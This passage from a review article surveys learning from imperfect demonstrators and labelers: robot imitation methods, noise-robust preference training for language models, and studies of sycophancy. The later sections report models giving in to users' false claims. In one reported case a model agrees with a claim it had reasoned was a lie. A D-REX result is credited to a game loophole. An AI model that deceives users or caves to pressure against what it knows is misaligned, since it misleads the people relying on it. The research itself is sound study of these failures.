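In one test, only one of ten simulated demonstrators was competent at crossing a small grid with obstacles. The method scored 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, and cloning scored 0.18. Skill can also vary with the situation. When three demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks and nearly random at the other two, the learner scored 0.70 across all three tasks, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

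The gains were smaller with human data. Robomimic is a public collection of demonstrations by people steering simulated robot arms. In one of its tasks, six operators of varying skill fit a square nut onto a rod. The table compares success rates with those of a strong version of cloning.

| Demonstrations used | Cloning | With estimated skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two worst operators | 39.3% | 46.7% |
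| Two best operators | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| All six operators | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Estimating skill made no difference on the full mixture, where it should have been most useful.

The method can also fail to separate a demonstrator's skill from the best policy. Suppose the owner puts glasses in the cupboard 80 per cent of the time and her son does so 65 per cent of the time. These rates fit skill levels of 0.6 and 0.3 if the cupboard is always right, but they fit levels of 1 and 0.5 equally well if the best policy is to use the cupboard 80 per cent of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can tell these explanations apart if it is given the skills each situation requires and those requirements overlap enough.

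More seriously, the model treats all mistakes as random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested it on mistakes that follow a pattern. Their six simulated demonstrators mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from a half-trained one, in proportions that depended on their skill. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the fully trained policy earned a reward of 6,766 and the half-trained one 1,266. With demonstrators' skill levels ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, Beliaev and colleagues' method earned 1,428 and cloning earned 1,342, so neither did much better than the half-trained policy. Across four simulated robots, estimating skill beat cloning on two and did worse on the other two.

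Pan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require mistakes to be random. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator an action came from. Because all the demonstrators mix the same two policies in different proportions, the classifier's predictions help the learner separate the actions into two groups. The method scored 6,085 on Ant. However, it also trains in the simulator, whereas Beliaev and colleagues' method learns only from recordings, so the better error model may not explain the whole difference.

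The classifier doesn't identify which group is the good one. The skill estimates can therefore come out reversed, with 0.9 for a demonstrator whose level is 0.1, just as labels alone can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.8 from one of 0.2. Pan and colleagues resolve this by having an expert check a few actions, and in their tests one action was enough. The method no longer requires knowing how skilled each demonstrator is, but it relies on the expert's checks being correct.

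### Asking an observer for confidence scores

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, rely more heavily on an outside judge. They point out that basketball fans can often recognise good play without being able to produce it. An observer scores a fifth of the recorded actions by the probability that each came from the best policy. One of their two methods trains a classifier to score the rest, then weights every action by its score, so an action scored 0.9 counts nine times as much as one scored 0.1.

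A third of the demonstrations came from the best policy and the rest from two half-trained ones. Both methods clearly outperformed learners that ignored the scores or used only the scored actions, and one of them learned near-optimal policies in four simulated robot tasks. But the scores came from a classifier that the researchers had trained in advance to imitate a human judge.

To test how both methods handle wrong scores, Wu and colleagues added random noise with an average of zero to the scores on a single task, and both performed well. Such noise raises some scores and lowers others, so much of it cancels out. They didn't test errors that push the same scores up every time, such as those of an observer who always overrates flashy play.

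Confidence scores may also be hard to get. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had none when comparing its method with these two, and used each demonstrator's reward instead. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) describes a learner that works out the scores itself by checking how good a policy they lead to. The learner then depends on its measure of a good policy.

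### Learning from a ranking

An observer who can't say how good a demonstration is may still know which of two is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and fits a reward function that gives the better ones a higher total. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two demonstrations,

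P(the second ranks higher) = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Boltzmann formula for pairs, without β. The robot then learns by trial and error to earn as much of this reward as it can. If the better demonstrations spill less water, it can infer that spilling none would be better still, even if no demonstrator managed it.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations of each from a partly trained player. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring more than twice as high in four of them. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. But a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the learner will infer the right reward. In Hero, the demonstrations were ranked correctly, yet T-REX scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration.

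Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with wrong rankings. On a one-legged hopping robot, they randomly swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking, and T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. Swapping neighbours mostly mixes up demonstrations of similar quality, so these are the mildest errors a ranker could make. They then paid people online to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations and used the most common of six answers for each pair. These answers were right 63 to 88 per cent of the time, and T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

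None of these tests used a ranker with a consistent bias. In the extreme case, where the ranker reverses the whole ranking, the formula gives the same result as changing the sign of the reward, so the robot would learn to do badly on purpose.

Later that year, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the ranker. Their method, D-REX, works in four steps:

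1. Clone the demonstrations to get a policy.
2. Run this policy while replacing more and more of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the results, on the assumption that more randomness makes them worse.
4. Learn a reward from the ranking, as T-REX does.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs in each. Its very high score in the game Q\*bert came from a known loophole. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

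This method needs no observer and no estimate of the demonstrator's skill, but she must do better than random. It also assumes that whatever she does consistently is what she wants, so it can mistake her habits for her goals. Suppose the owner always puts the crystal with the tumblers because she can't tell them apart. The cloned policy does the same, and random actions make it do so less often. D-REX therefore ranks the runs with the most misplaced crystal highest and learns that crystal belongs with the tumblers.

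### Assuming that most demonstrations are good

Another approach assumes that bad demonstrations are rare. The learner looks for the goal that explains most of the data and treats whatever doesn't fit as an anomaly. In 2014, Zheng and colleagues applied this idea to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, assuming that noise in the demonstrator's behaviour is sparse. According to Brown and colleagues, Zheng's method tolerates a few bad demonstrations without anyone having to label them, but it needs most of the demonstrations to come from experts.

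Suppose a robot learns where to put the crystal from 100 recordings made in a family's kitchen. In 60 of them, people put it in the cabinet, and in 40 they put it with the tumblers. A robot that assumes most recordings are good will use the cabinet. If the 60 came from guests who didn't know the kitchen, it learns the guests' habit and dismisses the family's demonstrations as noise. The recordings look the same whether the guests or the family made the 60, so the robot's choice depends on its assumption about the majority.

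Pan and colleagues tested a 2020 method by Tangkaratt and colleagues that makes this assumption, using data where 50 or 90 per cent of the actions came from the half-trained policy. On Ant, the method scored 102 with 50 per cent and 2 with 90 per cent, while a standard imitation method trained only on the good actions scored more than 5,500 in both cases. Tangkaratt's method also did far worse than the standard one on the other three robots. But Pan and colleagues didn't test it on mostly good data, so it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from breaking its assumption.

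Their own method doesn't need the majority to be good, but its second stage needs a figure for the share of actions to treat as good. They set this figure to the true share in the main tests, then varied it on Ant.

| True good share | Assumed good share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5,404 |
| 50% | 50% | 6,085 |
| 50% | 60% | 3,641 |
| 50% | 70% | 2,383 |
| 10% | 5% | 5,888 |
| 10% | 10% | 5,932 |
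| 10% | 20% | 1,757 |

Underestimating the share of good actions did little harm, because the learner still had good examples, only fewer of them, whereas overestimating it made the learner accept bad ones. When half the actions were good, an overestimate of ten percentage points did more damage than an underestimate of forty. This result matches the asymmetry that Ghosal and colleagues found for β, though it comes from a single simulated robot.

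### An agent that knows the expert's competence

The opposite approach is to tell the learner how good the demonstrator is. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) does this for an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the reward each choice brings. Before it starts, the agent sees a few of an expert's choices and their rewards.

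The model describes the expert with two numbers. Deliberateness, the familiar β, is how reliably she picks the option she thinks is best. Knowledgeability, λ, is how close her beliefs about the options are to the truth. A low β produces random errors, while a low λ produces systematic ones, because she keeps choosing an option she wrongly believes is best.

When the agent had the correct numbers, ten demonstrations greatly reduced its regret over the next 1,000 choices, and the benefit grew with the expert's competence. An agent that used the recorded rewards but treated the expert's choices as random, which amounts to β̂ = 0, gained very little from the same demonstrations.

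Hao and colleagues then had the agent assume values of β from 1 to 20 when the expert's true β was 10. The agent did worse as the error grew, but it still clearly outperformed both the agent that treated the expert's choices as random and one that ignored the demonstrations. The same was true when λ was wrong.

This is weaker evidence that over-trust is harmless than it may seem. With a β of 10, the expert picks the worse of two options that differ by half a unit only about once in 150 times, so assuming a β of 20 overestimates someone who is already very good. The researchers didn't test a β̂ of 10 for an expert whose true β was 1. The agent also kept receiving true rewards, which could correct what it had wrongly learned from the expert, and a robot that has only demonstrations can't recover this way.

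When nobody can supply β, Hao and colleagues estimate it from the demonstrations. In one method, they assume that the less varied an expert's choices are, the more deliberate she is. By that standard, the owner who always puts the crystal with the tumblers is extremely deliberate. She may be, but she is acting on a false belief, which only λ can account for. Hao and colleagues say λ can hardly be estimated, because a single environment provides only one example of how far the expert's beliefs are from the truth.

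### Robot data in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robot arms mostly tries to select good demonstrations before training. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that score a demonstration's own properties, such as consistency, from those that score its usefulness to the robot.

In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several selection methods on Robomimic, which Beliaev and colleagues had also used. Each task had 300 successful demonstrations from operators at three levels of skill. They trained robots on each method's selection, on random selections of the same size and on all 300. None of the methods did significantly better than using everything, although the results leave room for modest gains. On the nut task, training on all the demonstrations gave a success rate of 79.7 per cent, while the best selection, which dropped a quarter of them, gave 82.4 per cent.

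Favouring skilled operators didn't necessarily help. Keeping the 75 shortest demonstrations gave a set with 60 from the most skilled operators and three from the least skilled. Robots trained on it succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for a random 75. Short demonstrations also contain fewer steps to learn from, which may have hidden some of the benefit of skill. A method that selected for variety kept 51 demonstrations from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled, and robots trained on that set succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time.

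In Beliaev and colleagues' experiments, plain cloning succeeded 66 per cent of the time with the two best operators' demonstrations and 78 per cent with everyone's. Clumsy demonstrations may show the robot how to recover from positions that skilled operators never get into. But every demonstration in these data eventually succeeded, so the operators differed in skill but not in what they were trying to do. The results are therefore not evidence that a robot can safely copy people who put things in the wrong place.

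Quality scores can also measure something other than quality. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes ranking demonstrations by the spectral power of the arm's movements, as a sign of poor control, and reports consistent improvements. Xu and colleagues show that this score depends only on how long the demonstration lasts and how far the arm's positions are from the origin, so playing the same positions in a jumbled order would not change it. On the nut task, it ranked demonstrations almost exactly by duration, so a learner that uses it in effect assumes that faster operators are more skilled.

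Methods that judge usefulness avoid this problem but need a measure of success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes CUPID, which estimates how each demonstration affects the trained robot's performance. Robots trained on CUPID's selections did better than those trained on other methods' selections, even though CUPID's scored worse on a measure of quality. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each demonstration helps the robot predict separate validation examples. It reports that, on real robots, success rates were up to 30 per cent higher than with methods that compare states and actions. But if the validation examples contain the operators' bad habits, the method will favour demonstrations that share them.

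How researchers measure success can also change whether selecting demonstrations appears to help. Xu and colleagues first tested each robot 50 times at several points in training and reported its best result. By this measure, keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations raised success on the nut task from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent. They then tested the same training runs 200 times each, only at the end of training and with a different set of starting conditions. Success was 80.5 per cent with all the demonstrations and 79.5 per cent with the shortest three quarters.

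## Language models: assumed label errors in training and trust in corrections in conversation

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn from large collections of human judgements, some of which are wrong. In preference training, a person or another AI model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and the language model is trained to agree with these choices. A developer can build an assumed error rate for the choices into this training. After release, people also correct the model in conversation. The model has no explicit error rate for these people, but its replies show how much it trusts their corrections.

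### A constant chance of a random answer

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used preference training on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and typically took three to five seconds to choose the better one. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted their choices with the Boltzmann formula for pairs, and an agent trained on that reward while the contractors kept choosing.

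The researchers' one change to the formula was to assume that one answer in ten is random, because people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one clip is far better than the other. This is the mixed model that limited the damage from a wrong answer about the pan.

Under this model, an answer's probability always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so one label can shift the odds between any two candidate reward functions by at most 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Without the constant, the shift has no limit. For example, if the two functions rank a pair of clips in opposite orders, each scoring them 10 units apart, one mistaken label would shift the odds by about 22,000 to 1.

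The constant also weakens valid corrections. If the learner's current reward function puts the odds against a label at 400 to 1, the constant cuts that label's effect on the reward function to about 4 per cent of what it would otherwise be. This is sensible if the label is a mistake. But if the reward function is confidently wrong, the labels that could correct it have little effect.

Christiano and colleagues removed several other parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed, but they did not remove this constant. They also compared the contractors with a simulated overseer who made no mistakes. On most of the Atari games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as the same number of error-free labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer error-free labels. The researchers suggest this was because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed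 with one another or worked at an uneven pace. On a simulated four-legged robot, the contractors' labels worked better than the error-free ones, apparently because the contractors had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

### Two ways to allow for wrong labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward function. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it since preference training began. Let the margin m be the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other answer, multiplied by a constant. DPO adjusts the model to reduce the loss

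L(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)),

which shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study what to do when errors reverse a fraction ε of the labels. One option is label smoothing, which Mitchell described in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It treats every label as partly its own opposite, in proportion to the assumed error rate ε̂:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε̂)·L(m) + ε̂·L(−m).

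Chowdhury and colleagues propose subtracting the opposite label and rescaling the result:

unbiased loss = [(1 − ε̂)·L(m) − ε̂·L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε̂).

If ε̂ is correct, this loss equals, on average, the loss DPO would have computed from error-free labels, which is why they call it unbiased. The loss can't restore the information that the errors destroyed, so by their bound the model needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to do as well as it would with error-free ones. That is nearly three times as many at an error rate of 20 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

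### What a wrong assumption does

Suppose one answer in a pair really is better, and measure the margin in its favour. A label is right with probability 1 − ε, and the unbiased loss then gives the right ordering a weight of (1 − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂). With probability ε the label is wrong, and the right ordering gets −ε̂/(1 − 2ε̂). Averaging the two, and doing the same for the reversed ordering, gives

weight on the right ordering = (1 − ε − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂)

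weight on the reversed ordering = (ε − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂).

The table shows these weights when 20 per cent of labels are wrong, along with those for smoothing.

| Assumed ε̂ | Unbiased loss: right | Unbiased loss: reversed | Smoothing: right | Smoothing: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
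| 0.3 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

When both weights are between 0 and 1, they are the probabilities that the trained model will give to the two orderings, if it can fit the pair exactly. A developer who uses the unbiased loss and assumes a 10 per cent error rate leaves a weight of 0.125 on the mistakes. That is over-trust, but it improves on the 0.20 that plain DPO leaves.

Assuming 30 per cent is much worse. The weight on the reversed ordering becomes negative, so the loss falls as the model gets worse at predicting that ordering. Since L(−m) grows without limit as the margin m grows, the total loss has no lower bound. The push towards a larger margin fades as m grows when ε̂ is correct, but with ε̂ = 0.3 it levels off at a quarter of the strongest push plain DPO can give, so training keeps increasing the margin until something else stops it.

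This happens because the labels agree with one another more often than they could if the assumption were true. If people erred 30 per cent of the time, they would pick the better answer at most 70 per cent of the time. They pick it 80 per cent of the time, so the correction produces a probability above 100 per cent.

A wrong ε̂ does less harm with smoothing. Assuming too many errors makes the model less confident, but it still favours the right ordering as long as ε and ε̂ are both below one half. However, smoothing makes the model underconfident even when ε̂ is correct. In the example, the model gives the right ordering a probability of 68 per cent, although 80 per cent of the labels are right.

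In real data, people also disagree because neither answer is clearly better. The unbiased loss has no lower bound on a pair whenever the share of labels against the majority is smaller than ε̂. A pair with one label has none against it, so the loss on that pair has no lower bound even if ε̂ is correct. The model can't adjust each pair separately, so opposing labels on similar pairs restrain it. The guarantees in *Provably Robust DPO* also assume a limit on the size of the model's parameters.

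Christiano and colleagues' constant is a third way to use an assumed rate, and it avoids the runaway. It also leads to extreme margins if the assumed rate is too high, but its push weakens as the margin grows. Its drawback, as described above, is that it barely responds to labels that contradict a confident model.

### Tests of the two losses

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a small language model trained to complete film reviews positively, with an automatic sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs after reversing 40 per cent of the labels at random. The unbiased loss earned an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Plain DPO earned 0.88 and smoothing only 0.83. Smoothing's low score is unsurprising if ε̂ was also 0.4, because the right and reversed orderings then get weights of 0.52 and 0.48, and the model learns almost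 no preference between them. When the researchers trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing raised the average from 0.78 to 0.87, and the unbiased loss raised it to 0.94.

They also used a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, where nobody knows the true error rate. They tried ε̂ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. With that value and a seven-billion-parameter model, the unbiased loss improved the win rate by 51 per cent over the starting model, compared with 46 for plain DPO and 39 for smoothing.

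The researchers chose 0.1 by checking the model against other labels from the same collection, which also contained mistakes, so it does not measure how often people erred. Higher values may have failed because they exceeded the true error rate. The runaway at ε̂ = 0.3 follows mathematically from the loss, but neither experiment tested it by deliberately setting ε̂ wrong on data with a known error rate.

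If it does occur in practice, trusting the labels too much is the safer mistake with the unbiased loss. Ghosal and colleagues, who studied robots that infer a goal from a few answers, recommended erring toward trusting the answers too little. The two recommendations are compatible because distrust has different effects in the two systems. A low β̂ makes each answer count for less, while a high ε̂ in the unbiased loss makes the learner infer more from any agreement it finds.

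### How often label-givers disagree

Setting ε̂ well requires some idea of the true rate. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another noise-tolerant training method, cites studies estimating that 20 to 40 per cent of preferences are wrong or ambiguous, whether the labels come from people or AI models. It also cites a finding that raising the noise rate by 10 per cent can reduce DPO's win rate by 30 per cent.

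Agreement between labelers is easier to measure than error. In *TaP* (2025), people and AI models compared pairs of answers and could declare a tie. People agreed with AI models about 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent in the best case. Different AI models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, considerably more often than people agreed with other people.

If every pair had a right answer and errors were independent, two equally accurate labelers who agree 80 per cent of the time would each be wrong about 11 per cent of the time, or about 5 per cent if they agree 90 per cent of the time. But AI models that learned from similar text may share biases that lead them to agree on wrong labels, which would make the estimated error rate too low. Disagreement between people can make the estimate too high, since two people may want different things from an answer. Neither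 figure includes mistakes that all labelers make because they see only part of what the model did.

Using a single ε̂ also assumes that every label is equally doubtful. *RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates each annotator's reliability, using a method based on Dawid and Skene's, and weights each label by how likely it is to be correct. It attributes uneven label quality to causes such as inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and annotators who make little effort or sabotage the data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* works on the same principle.

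Such methods judge labels partly by other evidence, so they can repeat the robot's mistake of distrusting an owner who contradicts it. Suppose a label-giver is right 80 per cent of the time and the model gives her preferred answer a 10 per cent chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the model will then give her label only a 31 per cent chance of being correct. If the model was wrong, it will discount a label that should have corrected it.

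Outside information about reliability would avoid this circle, but it may not help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tried weighting comparisons by signals such as the rater's English proficiency, fatigue or consistency, on six collections of subjective preferences. The best signal made no measurable difference to how well the method predicted preferences on four collections, and weighting made the predictions worse on the other two. This suggests that on matters of taste, obvious signs of a careless rater are little help in deciding which labels to ignore, but it doesn't rule out methods that infer reliability from the labels themselves.

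### Advice with a stated accuracy

In conversation, a language model has no ε̂ to inspect, so the closest substitute is to tell it how accurate an adviser is and see whether it weights the advice correctly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B and several other models.

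Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers read its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, had given the same answer or the other one. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could vary its answer and stated accuracy freely. In some versions they hid Gemma's first answer from it, which is impossible with a human participant.

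As with the glass, the learner should accept a correction only if its source is more accurate than the learner's own judgement. The table shows how Gemma compared with this standard without access to its first answer.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
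| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma therefore treated an opposing adviser with a stated accuracy of 60 per cent roughly as if it were right 92 per cent of the time. It even deferred to an adviser who was only guessing. Across all stated accuracies, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule.

A learner with a single Ĉ gives "right" and "wrong" equal and opposite weights, so no value of Ĉ fits both results. A Ĉ that is too high would not explain why agreeing advice changed Gemma's confidence only 1.10 times as much as it should have.

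When given opposing advice, Gemma switched answers 39 per cent of the time if it could see its first answer and 85 per cent of the time if that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also made it more confident even when the adviser gave no opinion. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average about 9 percentage points too high with the answer visible and 30 points too low with it hidden. In an ordinary conversation the model can see what it said earlier, so its tendency to keep its own answer and its oversensitivity to criticism partly offset each other.

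Gemma did more than copy the answer it was shown. When Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and then replaced its answer with the wrong one, it abandoned the replacement about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the visible answer was its own.

### Harmful and helpful changes of mind

Most users say that an answer is wrong without stating how accurate they are. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), models in a 2023 experiment reversed 46 per cent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy, but a reversal is only harmful if the first answer was right. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a later benchmark, SycEval, in which models gave in to the user about 58 per cent of the time and changed from wrong to right more often than from right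 to wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both kinds of change in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then read "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. Some of the results are below, with length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model and questions | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
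|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

The losses for Qwen3-4B and OLMo 2 are small enough to be due to chance. Longer replies mainly increased the share of mistakes that the models corrected.

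If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers and abandons a fraction k of its right ones, being challenged raises its accuracy only when

a < c / (c + k).

A model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose. OLMo 2 would have benefited only if its initial accuracy on the science questions had been below 74 per cent, but it started at 77. The same trade-off decided whether the hotel assistant should ask Alice, but here the break-even rule describes what a model did rather than what it should do.

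The user in this experiment challenges every answer, so the challenge contains no information about whether the answer is right. A learner that knew this would give the challenge no weight. The models still gained from it, because it led them to work through the question again. A high rate of changed answers therefore doesn't show that a model trusts its user too much.

Lee also tried to reduce harmful changes by adjusting the models' internal activity. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, the strongest adjustment cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 per cent to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 per cent to 1.5, so accuracy stayed the same. Lee then varied the adjustment according to the first answer, to make the model keep right answers and reconsider wrong ones. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, this raised accuracy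 by 6.9 points, but with a classifier's predictions it gained at most 0.4. The model lacked a good enough estimate of its own accuracy, and making it more or less willing to change all its answers couldn't provide one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update.

### Rechecking, deferring and giving in

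Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They compared each reply to a challenge with a reply to the same conversation without the challenge, because models sometimes change their answers when just asked again.

On moral questions, the result depended on how the user objected. A user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points, but one who only expressed doubt raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Across ten of the models, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no relation to the ranking under expressions of doubt, although the two rankings were more similar when models had to answer yes or no. Claude Opus 5 didn't yield to a stated opinion or an expression of doubt, however uncertain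 the model was. A Ĉ fitted to one wording would therefore poorly predict responses to the other.

A stated opinion changed most models' answers far more when the models were unsure, as it should for a learner that weighs evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on questions where its own answers varied between attempts, but still 17.5 points on questions it had answered the same way all 21 times.

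The researchers then used arithmetic problems, where they could tell which changes were corrections. When challenged with a stated opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It usually did so by redoing the calculation. It showed working in 15 per cent of its replies without a challenge and in 70 to 91 per cent under most of the polite challenges. The great majority of the challenged replies that showed working ended on the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. When it showed no working, it changed its answer 98 per cent of the time.

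Sonnet 4.6 responded to the objection by checking it, while Haiku 4.5 mostly accepted it as correct. Only Haiku's behaviour resembles that of a learner with a high Ĉ. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full and correct derivation, challenges raised its rate of abandoning the right answer by 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when it had only the result. A derivation containing an error also made Sonnet 4.6 less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user expressed doubt, though it still found the mistake in many cases.

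Persistent users had more success. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who firmly believes something false and argues for it over up to 25 turns. The false beliefs were either factual errors or stereotypes. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's false belief.

| Model | Factual errors: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
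|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In 2 to 8 per cent of the conversations counted in the factual figures, the model failed to state the correct position at the start. Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. The test has no cases where the user is right, so it can't show whether the models that resisted longest would also resist valid corrections.

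A learner that counts each objection as independent evidence could fail in this way. Even with Ĉ = 0.6, 24 objections would multiply its odds against its answer by about 17,000. But these objections all come from one false belief, so together they deserve little more weight than the first, as with the owner's repeated mistakes about the crystal.

But that explanation assumes the model changed its mind, and often it may not have. Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50 to 89 per cent of them, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed on the twelfth turn, although it had reasoned that agreeing would be a lie. It had also planned to add a correction, but left it out.

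An explicit error rate affects a learner's beliefs and, through them, its actions. If a language model has the correct answer but gives a different one, the fault is different, and a better estimate of the user's accuracy wouldn't fix it. Conceding a factual point is also different from accepting a stop command. A model can let people stop it, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution, and still tell them they are wrong.

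### Where the yielding comes from

If people prefer answers that agree with them, and preference training treats their choices as correct, a model may learn to give in when users disagree with it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* credits Sharma and colleagues with tracing models' reversals to this kind of training signal.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Such models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, and then undergo preference training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushed back with increasingly elaborate arguments.

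| Model | After text prediction | After example conversations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Preference training made OLMo 3 slightly more likely to give way and the other two models less likely. Across the nine combinations of model and test, which also covered opinions and personal advice, it increased sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the tendency is already present in the earlier stages of training and that developers should look for its sources there too.

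All three models are small, and larger ones might learn more from preference training. The experiment compares stages of training rather than different values of ε̂. To test whether an assumed error rate affects how readily a model accepts corrections, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with different values of ε̂ and then challenge their right and wrong answers.
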